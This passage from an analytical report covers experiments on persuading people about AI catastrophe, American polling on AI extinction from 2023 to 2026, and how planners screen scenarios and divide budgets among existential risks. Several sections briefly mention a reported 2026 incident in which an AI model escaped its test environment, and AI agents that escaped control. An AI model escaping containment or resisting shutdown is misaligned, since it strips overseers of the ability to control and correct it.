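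Fairly good evidence therefore supports the advice to be vivid when the goal is to raise concern about a harm people can picture. The evidence is weak when the goal is to get people to act, and almost no evidence supports using vivid stories about extinction itself.

### Persuasion and accuracy

None of these experiments shows that a message brought anyone's beliefs closer to the truth. There was no agreed probability of catastrophe to compare the answers with, so the experiments could measure only whether people's beliefs changed and in which direction.

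In the AI Impacts poll, people tended to raise their estimates when they saw an argument alone and to lower them when they also saw counterarguments. If both groups started from similar estimates, at least one group's estimates moved away from the truth. A campaigner who tested the arguments without the counterarguments would have seen only the increase and judged the arguments a success.

The Harvard audience became more worried and more confident, and confidence rose most among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. It does suggest that people meant their new answers, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident in a false belief. The audience's median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% on a similar question that didn't assume unimpeded development. The audience's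 estimate moved further from the researchers', so it became more accurate only if the researchers' estimate is much too low.

Experiments on conspiracy theories can get closer to measuring accuracy, because researchers can often check the claims. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI responds to a person's conspiracy belief with reasons and evidence. A control group talks with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats versus dogs, to show how far belief would have fallen anyway. If belief in a false theory falls further among people who discussed it than in the control group, they have become more accurate.

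Arguments can reduce belief in conspiracy theories without an appeal to authority. AIhub describes a study in which a chatbot's arguments reduced these beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. But Ashkinaze and colleagues note that chatbots can also increase them, and warn that their own writing tool could make an invented danger feel close, "regardless of accuracy".

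Researchers could test messages about catastrophe in a similar way by mixing real dangers with ones that scientists have ruled out. They could tell some people a vivid story about a pandemic and others the same kind of story about a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. If belief rose equally for both, the stories would be persuasive but would not help people tell real dangers from false ones. The decoy argument about music comes closest to such a test so far, and people found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

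### What an honest communicator can use

The satellite experiment suggests that someone who wants to inform people rather than just alarm them should look for true details they don't know. About a third of participants' positive comments mentioned discovering how much they depended on satellites, often for card payments. Participants could check that fact, and it explained how a distant attack would affect them. The 14-month wait also made the danger concrete, but the number was invented, and readers had reason to question it. Because of the conjunction fallacy, a speaker who uses invented details should say which ones are only illustrations.

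Real incidents are better material than fiction, but an honest speaker would add that one model's escape from a test environment does not show that the later steps to a catastrophe are likely.

Leaving out counterarguments may slightly raise people's estimates of the risk, but it also withholds relevant information. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed following each counterargument with a reply. This would give people more information, though nobody knows whether it would raise or lower their estimates.

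Advocates may not need to raise those estimates to win support for a policy. In the first round of the Engagious groups, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies tested included a duty to report incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Advocates can argue for such measures on their merits and describe the danger as accurately as possible.

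Telling people what experts think can reassure them. If a listener believes there is an 11% chance of catastrophe and hears that the typical expert says 5%, they may well lower their estimate. A campaigner would count that message as a failure, but the listener has learned something true about expert opinion.

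## American opinion on AI and extinction, 2023 to 2026

Unlike an experiment, which can isolate the effect of one message, a national poll reflects everything people have learned about AI from the news, films, politicians and their own use of it. A poll is therefore better at showing what people think than why they think it.

### Concern in 2023

In early April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned. Earlier questions might have influenced these answers, since one asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and another mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

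YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11. It dropped the question about superhuman intelligence, moved the mention of "profound risks" to after the question on extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Only 10% chose that answer. 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, almost the same as in the first poll.

AI ranked fifth among the nine causes of extinction in the second poll. Two-thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, two-thirds about world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, so some people will express concern about almost anything a pollster lists.

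Only 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, although 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy. As with the shortened fault trees, respondents probably thought of few causes when they answered the general question.

Being concerned about extinction is also different from thinking it likely. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called YouGov's wording ambiguous because people could answer according to how likely they think extinction is or how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

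### Why some people disagreed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey that asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by the reasons given, counting more than one reason per comment where needed.

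| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement probably prompted many of the comments about other problems by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who rejected the comparison may still have favored doing something about AI.

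Only about ten people mentioned science fiction. This is some evidence against the idea that people dismiss the danger because it resembles films, though they may not know or admit what influenced them.

Those who said "not yet" often relied on the fact that AI had not caused a catastrophe so far. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. These observations about the AI of 1984 and 2023 are weak evidence about much more capable systems. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated AI's current limits as reason enough not to prepare, without considering how long preparation might take.

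The comments about control have lost more plausibility since then. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed". The Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which an OpenAI model reportedly escaped its test environment, undermines that claim.

### With and without a list

People rarely mention AI when they have to think of causes of extinction themselves. Rethink Priorities cites a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, in which about 7% of Americans named AI among the three most likely causes by 2100. In its own survey of 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities estimated the share at 9%, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

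When YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three causes from a list, 17% chose AI. That was almost double the share who named AI when people wrote down their own causes. The list should, if anything, have lowered AI's share, because people chose about two causes from it on average but usually wrote down three of their own. The share for climate change did fall, from 58% to 38%.

Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In both cases, a list makes them more likely to choose AI, because it supplies the idea and shows that it is an acceptable answer. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking people which causes they had considered but not written down.

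These open-ended surveys date from 2024 or earlier. Repeating them would be a better test of whether the danger has become familiar than asking another question that names it.

### The polls of September 2026

By mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online poll of 2,064 adults that Public First ran for *Politico* from September 13 to 15. In the poll, 63% rated the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity as at least moderate, with 17% calling it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate.

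CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30 and found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. Some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than an AI takeover.

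### Which claim has majority support

The 46% in 2023 and the 63% and 73% in 2026 come from different questions, and other polls don't fit a steady rise, so these figures don't establish an increase.

In autumn 2025, a year before the September warnings, 53% of respondents to a poll reported by Android Central thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". In the early summer 2026 poll that Jain describes, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens in February and March for *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) and found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is lower than the 2023 figure for AI alone, even though the 2026 question covered any technology, including AI.

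The table puts these results in order of size and adds a 2023 poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

| What people agreed with | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 2023 | 76% |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
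| At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | Autumn 2025 | 53% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |

The wording mostly gets stronger from top to bottom, while the dates follow no particular order. About three-quarters of people agree that AI *could* threaten humanity, which is close to a judgment of possibility, and voters already agreed in 2023. Far fewer say extinction is *likely*. The two questions about likelihood differ by 26 points, perhaps because people can take "destroy humanity" to mean ruining society rather than killing everyone.

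None of these answers gives a probability, and asking for a number would bring its own problems, as the "1 in X" survey showed.

### Liberals changed and conservatives did not

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best comparison over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end the human race. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If liberals are between a quarter and a third of adults and nobody else's views changed, the national figure would have risen by only five or six points, to just over 50%. The increase would be larger if moderates also became more worried.

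The political gap seems to be recent. For *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. surveyed 403 people in the United States in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from misinformation to superintelligence. Political views did not predict how concerned people were overall. The online sample was small, and the list did not include extinction. By early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about a technology ending the human race.

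The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll for *The Economist*, conducted on September 18–21, 2026, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Most people on both sides accept that the danger exists, and they differ more about how serious it is.

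Liberals and conservatives started from nearly the same level of concern, and the actual chance of extinction is the same for both. Conservatives have underreacted if events since 2023 were strong evidence of danger, and liberals have overreacted if those events were weak evidence, but the polls can't show how strong the evidence was.

### What could have changed opinion

Pollsters have rarely asked the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes. Answers to the few repeated questions suggest that many Americans turned against AI before September 2026.

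Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Semafor reported that in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

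The share of adults who described themselves as concerned about AI did not rise between 2025 and 2026, although more people came to expect harm from AI over roughly the same period. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a March survey, 47% of adults picked "concerned" from a list of feelings about advances in AI and 54% picked "cautious". Both figures were the same in YouGov's *AI* (2026), from a survey that ended in April 2026.

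The September warnings therefore can't explain the earlier increase in hostility to AI, but they may have increased fear of extinction in particular. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported rising worry after a week of warnings, which suggests that American politics was not the only cause. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require polls that asked the same question about extinction just before and just after them. The figures for liberals and conservatives come from polls more than three years apart, so they include the effects of everything that happened in between.

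People also had reasons to doubt the warnings. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. A call to slow down is more credible when slowing down would cost the speaker money, but people can think a speaker is sincere and still doubt their judgment.

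The effect of reported incidents on opinion is even harder to separate from the effect of the warnings. In July and August, most participants in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, so the incident had probably changed few minds by then. By September, the warnings were partly about AI agents that had escaped control. Anyone who became worried that month may have been reacting to the incident, the warnings, or both.

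Visible progress in AI probably contributed too, though some of the most striking examples, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, came after all these polls. If using capable AI made people fear it, frequent users should be more worried than others. In 2023 they were: 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. But many early users may have been young, and younger people worried more about AI anyway. In August 2026 Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. That question was broader than the one about extinction, so the two results don't show that users became calmer.

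Warnings, incidents and new AI abilities were news for everyone, so they can't by themselves explain why only liberals became more worried. Politicians' statements might explain the difference. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and argued that a slowdown would help China. This could have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, or it could have made liberals, who mostly oppose him, take the danger more seriously. Most of his own voters still don't consider the risk small. The change of president may also have mattered, if people trust a powerful technology less when the other party is in charge of regulating it. Late in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest.

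Interviewing the same people repeatedly would rule out the possibility that different people answered each time or that worried people started calling themselves liberal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed the same 1,241 panel members in early 2026 and again in June and July. Another round could show who changed their minds after September, though the reasons would remain uncertain because everyone was exposed to the same news. Later polls would show whether the worry lasts or fades, as interest in flood insurance and asteroids did after the events that had raised it.

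### Stated belief and behavior

AI does not seem to dominate the politics of the 17% of Americans who say it is almost certain to destroy humanity, though one would expect it to if they really believed that. In Jain's poll, more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely did not name AI among their two most important issues. They made up a quarter of all voters in the poll. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

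Some people may say "likely" to express dislike of AI or the companies that build it, without meaning it literally. Others may mean it but expect the catastrophe long after the next election. Someone who can't pay the rent can reasonably rank the cost of living above a danger decades away.

People may also feel powerless. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned *The Terminator*, adding that "people relate to that", and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

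People can also consistently worry about AI and use it every day, because one person who stops using it barely changes the risk. Their support for policies is a more relevant test, and it fits their concern better. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The poll also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, which Fortune describes, found that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

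Survey respondents can support a policy without giving anything up, however, and support for a pause has not clearly grown. In April 2023, 57% to 61% supported a six-month pause on some AI development, depending on which of three wordings YouGov used. In September 2026, 48% told *Politico*'s pollsters that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted to continue for the benefits. The pause in the later question had no stated end, and the question mentioned benefits, which may explain the lower figure. Many people are also reluctant to condemn AI itself. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), almost half of respondents rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

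### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic polled its own staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the comparison in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

Anthropic's staff know more about how fast AI is improving and may have seen models that the company has not released. But people who expect little from AI are unlikely to work at an AI company, and many of the staff would profit if their forecast came true. Events since the survey favor their forecast. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least comparable to a Nobel-level discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and a discovery in medicine or chemistry may also need slow laboratory work. In the forecasting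 tournament, the people who expected faster progress were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

Neither group's answer is an estimate of the danger, because people can expect major discoveries from AI, or fear a catastrophe, without expecting both. If 63% of adults see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity and only 39% expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, then at least 24% see the risk without expecting the discovery by then. Many of them may think the danger is still distant, which would help explain why so few voters treat it as a pressing issue.

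## Choosing which risks to prepare for: scenario screening and dividing a budget

Governments and companies have to prepare for some dangers and not others, even when few voters treat any of them as pressing. They first decide which dangers to consider, then how to divide money among them. A danger that sounds implausible can be excluded at the first stage or given less money at the second.

### How planners discard scenarios

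In scenario planning, a group imagines several different futures and asks how its plans would fare in each. The oil company Shell ran a well-known scenario exercise in 1972. Derbyshire and colleagues describe the most common version today. A group lists the forces that affect an issue and draws diagrams of how those forces lead to different outcomes. For each diagram, the group names the two most extreme outcomes it still finds plausible. It then picks the two diagrams it considers most uncertain and important, combines their outcomes into four futures, and writes a story about each.

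If nobody in the group finds an outcome plausible, the group leaves it out of those four stories without estimating its probability or asking what it would cost to prepare.

Planners require every scenario to be plausible but have no shared definition of plausibility, according to *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019). *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, counts a scenario as plausible if it can happen, and treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, require enough evidence that the scenario could occur. An AI catastrophe might pass the looser test and fail the stricter one, depending on what a group accepts as evidence.

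In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) reports an experiment on how people judge whether a scenario is plausible. She explains that these judgments vary with the method planners use to build the scenarios. Derbyshire and colleagues cite her work, among others, for the view that people compare a scenario with their existing picture of the world. They also cite a study by Walton and colleagues in which participants judged scenarios by "what has gone on before".

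In *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, Braunreiter et al. (2023) found that executives at Swiss utilities could choose from many energy scenarios but often relied on a few, partly because they knew the organizations that published them. The Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research group that reviewed more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009, warns that planners do not always state their assumptions about what is plausible. If they don't write down why they rejected a scenario, nobody can later check their reasoning.

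### Asking for surprises

As a remedy, Derbyshire and colleagues propose asking for "surprising" outcomes instead of plausible ones. In their experiment, people asked for surprising house prices gave a much wider range than people asked for plausible or probable ones.

The results for COVID-19 were less consistent. The starting point was a month in which England had recorded 2,989 deaths. Among participants who saw a simple diagram of the causes, the average high value was about 5,700 for "plausible" and 41,000 for "surprising". A few enormous answers must have produced most of that difference, since the standard deviation was 124,000. Among those who saw the more complex diagram, the two averages were nearly the same, at about 12,000 and 12,600.

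The researchers measured how far apart people's high and low values were, but not whether the true figure fell between them. They also chose the quantities that participants estimated. Someone asked for a surprising number of coronavirus deaths will think of a larger number, but not of a different kind of disaster. The remedy may therefore help planners who have underestimated a known danger more than those who have left one out.

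Some risk assessors add a category called "other" for dangers that nobody has thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that such dangers can still surprise people who admit they exist. People in the fault-tree experiments also gave "all other problems" much too small a share, which suggests that assessors may give "other" too little weight.

### What happens without a screen

The objection to dropping plausibility is that planners would have no limit on what to consider. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, observes that people use plausibility to mark what is worth their attention, and don't want to waste effort on implausible proposals. The number of scenarios also grows quickly. Ten forces with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 combinations. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on event experiences*, a computer generated more than 1,000 scenarios, which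 the researchers cut to three.

This objection applies less to the procedure that Derbyshire and colleagues tested, which still uses only two outcomes per diagram and ends with four stories. But it does apply to the word "surprising", since a planner can always imagine something more surprising and has no obvious place to stop.

Planners can limit the number of scenarios in other ways. The researchers who cut 1,000 scenarios to three chose ones that were internally consistent and as different from each other as possible. *Future of work in 2050* cites the scenario planner Paul Schoemaker, who would remove scenarios whose trends run on different timescales, whose outcomes contradict each other, or that put major players in unlikely positions.

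Removing contradictions is sensible, but planners can see a contradiction where there is none. *Future of work in 2050* gives the example of growing use of both cashless transfers and cash machines, which it calls mutually exclusive. Both could rise if people made more payments overall. The test for unlikely positions reintroduces judgments of plausibility. It could easily have removed a scenario in which the heads of leading AI companies asked for slower development, as three of them did by September 2026.

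### The product rule for survival

Once a group has a list of dangers, it has to divide a budget among them. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to play the director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk and divide an imaginary $100 million among three disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much that probability would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their goal was to minimize the chance that any of the three would happen.

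If the disasters are independent and have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

S = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose we face two risks, one of 50% and one of 5%. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. Taking one percentage point off the larger risk raises that chance to 0.51 × 0.95, or 48.45%, while taking one point off the smaller risk raises it only to 0.5 × 0.96, or 48%. Avoiding the smaller disaster does no good in the half of futures where the larger one happens, but avoiding the larger one helps in 95% of futures.

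More generally, lowering a risk *p* by a small amount *d* raises the overall chance of survival by *d* × S/(1 − *p*). If each million dollars lowers the risk by *a*, the next million should go wherever *a*/(1 − *p*) is highest. In the example, a project against the 5% risk is better only if it removes more than 1.9 times as many percentage points per dollar as a project against the 50% risk. As spending lowers a risk, its ratio falls. Once that ratio matches the next-highest one, the two risks should share the money. Elga and colleagues prove that this division is best when each dollar spent on a risk lowers it by the same amount.

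The rule can recommend choices that look wrong. Suppose the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

### How people divided the money

In the first experiment, 783 people each solved six of 120 such problems. They spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best divisions averaged 0.83 and people's averaged 1.03. A split of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80, and one of 50%, 25% and 25% has an entropy of 1.04.

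Part of that gap may come from averaging. If half of a group gives everything to one risk and the other half gives everything to another, the average division is even although nobody divided the budget evenly. The paper's wording suggests that the researchers compared average divisions for each problem.

People also gave too little weight to how bad each risk already was. Their choices fitted a simple rule of thumb for weighing the chance of surviving a disaster and the effect of spending on it separately, without working out the ratio. This rule comes closest to the best divisions with a weight of 3.63 on survival and 2.98 on the effect of spending. The weights that fitted people's choices were 0.97 and 2.39. People were nearly sensitive enough to what the money could achieve, but only about a quarter as sensitive as they should have been to the chance of survival. Averaging would not easily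 explain why one weight was so much further off than the other.

The same rule of thumb with better weights produces divisions close to the best ones, with a correlation of 0.87. People might therefore divide a budget much better without using the exact formula, if they learned to give more to the worst risks.

Elga and colleagues tried two other ways of presenting the problems. They described spending to 797 people as raising the chance of avoiding a disaster. They gave another 492 people the same description and also showed them how many times higher that chance would be if the whole budget went to one disaster. Neither version helped. The weight on survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40, and the correlation between people's divisions and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about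 a third in the other versions.

The researchers conclude that the wording made little difference. One test they cite in support compared the average share per disaster across versions, but that average is always one-third because the three shares add up to 100%, so the test could not have found a difference. The lower correlations suggest that, if anything, the new versions made people's decisions worse.

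The loss from dividing a budget more evenly depends on the risks. Suppose the chances of surviving three disasters are 20%, 50% and 80%, and the whole budget would add 15 percentage points to any one of these chances. Without spending, the chance of surviving all three is 8%. Spending everything on the worst risk raises it to 14%. A 50–25–25 split that favors the worst risk raises it to 12.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller.

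Most published estimates of real existential risks are far lower than that. If the chances of surviving three risks are 90%, 95% and 99%, and the budget can add one percentage point to any one of them, splitting it equally among the three loses only about 4% of the possible gain. The size of the other risks then hardly matters, so a planner can mostly choose the project that lowers its own risk by the most points per dollar. An even split still loses much of the possible gain when projects differ greatly in effectiveness. If the whole budget could cut one small risk by 3 points, another by 1 point or a third by 0.2 points, splitting it equally would cut them by about 1.4 points in total instead of 3.

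### When "implausible" becomes zero

The researchers supplied the probabilities in the experiment, but real planners have to estimate their own, so misjudging a risk's plausibility can directly distort the budget. Suppose a planner faces a familiar risk with a probability of 5% and a strange one with a probability of 3%, and has enough money to lower either the familiar risk to 4% or the strange one to 1%.

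| Where the money goes | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92.15% |
| The familiar risk | 93.12% |
| The strange risk | 94.05% |

A planner who judges the strange risk impossible will spend the whole budget on the familiar one and get about half of the possible gain. The planner would make the same choice however cheap it was to prepare for the strange risk, because they believe its probability is already zero and can't be lowered.

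Someone who puts the strange risk at 0.3%, a tenth of its true size, would make the same choice at first. If they expect the money to remove two-thirds of the risk, it would seem to reduce the strange risk by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with one point for the familiar risk. But they would switch if the project against the strange risk fell to less than a fifth of its cost. Unlike a verdict of "impossible", a low estimate also gives people a reason to look for cheaper projects.

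### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A planner who never rounds a small probability down to zero has the opposite problem. Suppose someone claims there is a one in a trillion chance of losing 10²⁰ future lives. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 100 million lives, so preventing it would take priority over a project certain to save a million people. Anyone could get the whole budget by naming a large enough harm. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises a reward so large that it outweighs the victim's doubt.

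The product rule offers some protection against claims that a tiny risk deserves funding because so many future lives are at stake. It treats every extinction as the same loss, so removing a one-in-a-trillion risk can raise the chance of survival by at most one in a trillion. A project that cuts a larger risk by a tenth of a percentage point would raise it far more. However, the rule only covers how to divide money among existential risks, not how much a government should spend on them rather than on hospitals.

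Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This is practical, but the result depends on how people divide up the danger. A catastrophe with a 1% chance could happen by any of 20,000 separate routes, each with a chance of one in two million. A planner who applied the cutoff to each route would ignore them all, so the cutoff has to apply to the danger as a whole.

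It also matters how much is known about the basis for a probability. If nobody can describe how an action would cause a disaster, the action may be just as likely to prevent one. Ord and colleagues make this point about dropping a pencil. Derbyshire and colleagues report that current risk assessment frameworks require a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind a probability is, and they use this to argue against dismissing an extreme outcome because someone gave it a low probability. The same requirement also protects planners from basing a budget on made-up numbers. If little is known to support a probability, a planner can fund a small study before funding a large program.

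### Dividing a budget that includes AI

Most of the disputed estimates of AI risk are not tiny. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were the less worried group, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 260. With 8 billion people alive, that means about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations, so even their estimate justifies some spending.

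The worry about tiny probabilities is more relevant to individual projects. If a $1 million project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, at $125,000 each. If it lowers the chance by one in a trillion, each life saved costs $125 million. Nobody can reliably tell those two projects apart, so funders have to judge them partly on other grounds, such as whether the work would be useful even if the danger turned out small.

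Experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of eight about the danger from AI, but they would divide some budgets similarly. Superforecasters thought AI was about 5.1 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and the AI experts' median for AI was 5.5 times the nuclear experts' median for nuclear weapons. If a given sum removed the same fraction of either risk, both groups would expect it to prevent roughly five times as much risk when spent on AI. Their disagreement would mainly affect the total they were willing to spend.

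That agreement does not extend to every comparison. Superforecasters thought AI about 32 times as likely as disease to cause extinction, while the experts' medians differed by a factor of three. Priorities also depend on which outcome a planner wants to prevent. A planner who wants to prevent any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity might put nuclear weapons first, since superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause one.

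Two assumptions of the product rule are doubtful for AI. The risks are not independent, because AI could help someone engineer a disease. A safeguard that prevents this would lower both risks, and a government that gives each danger its own budget may undervalue it. The rule also needs an estimate of how much a given sum would lower the risk. Planners can estimate how many objects a new asteroid-search telescope would find, but they would find it much harder to estimate how far another $100 million of safety research would lower the risk from AI. Someone who thinks the danger is large but that money can't reduce it should spend no more than someone who thinks it is negligible.

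### Procedures for ranking unfamiliar risks

Planners can limit the effect of a feeling of implausibility by screening scenarios separately from estimating their probabilities. They would reject a scenario only for a reason they can write down, such as a contradiction or a violation of a well-tested physical law, and would give every other scenario at least a rough probability. If too many remained, they could estimate a varied sample first and keep the rest on a list. Derbyshire and colleagues tested only a small part of such a process, a change of wording, on individuals online. They say testing a full exercise would take several hundred motivated people working in teams for several days.

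Writing out the mechanism step by step lets other people check it. Its effect on the planners depends on the quality of what they write. In *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, 600 people read about an experiment on psychotherapy for weight loss, and an explanation of why the treatment was implausible made them less likely to believe far-fetched results, as a good explanation should. But *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models also swayed people's ratings of how plausible various answers to a question were. A fluent account of a mechanism can therefore make a scenario seem more plausible before anyone has checked the steps. The account also covers only one route to the disaster and can leave out a great deal, as Rutherford's correct calculation about proton beams did.

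Showing people a contrasting scenario does not reliably correct their forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a research review, describes experiments in which people saw optimistic scenarios, pessimistic ones, both or neither. Seeing an opposing scenario made their forecasts more extreme and increased their confidence in their first predictions. The review calls for more research on when scenarios improve accuracy.

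Asking for each probability in two formats, such as a percentage and "1 in X", would show planners which of their answers are stable. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public are good evidence that the format can change an answer enormously. AI's share of the total risk changed much less in those surveys. A group could therefore trust a ranking only if it stays the same in both formats, though the surveys did not test whether doing so leads to better spending.

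Planners can also decide in advance what evidence would change the ranking. For example, a government could commit to doubling its budget for AI safety if independent evaluators found that a model could resist being shut down. This would make it harder to explain the evidence away, or to react to a dramatic event that carries little information, as homeowners did when they saw a distant flood on television. The adversarial collaboration on AI tried something similar, and found that even one of its best questions would narrow the disagreement by only about 5%. Such commitments are probably better at making a government act on a warning sign than at getting opponents to agree.

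Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labeled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that they don't have to compare individual projects. They did not test this format. It should help with the arithmetic, but the labels would be only as accurate as the estimates behind them, and they would leave out any danger that planners had already screened out.

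None of these studies tested a whole procedure for ranking unfamiliar risks. Researchers could test such procedures in simulated worlds with hidden dangers whose true probabilities they know. They could give teams the same budget but different procedures, then count how many worlds survived under each one.
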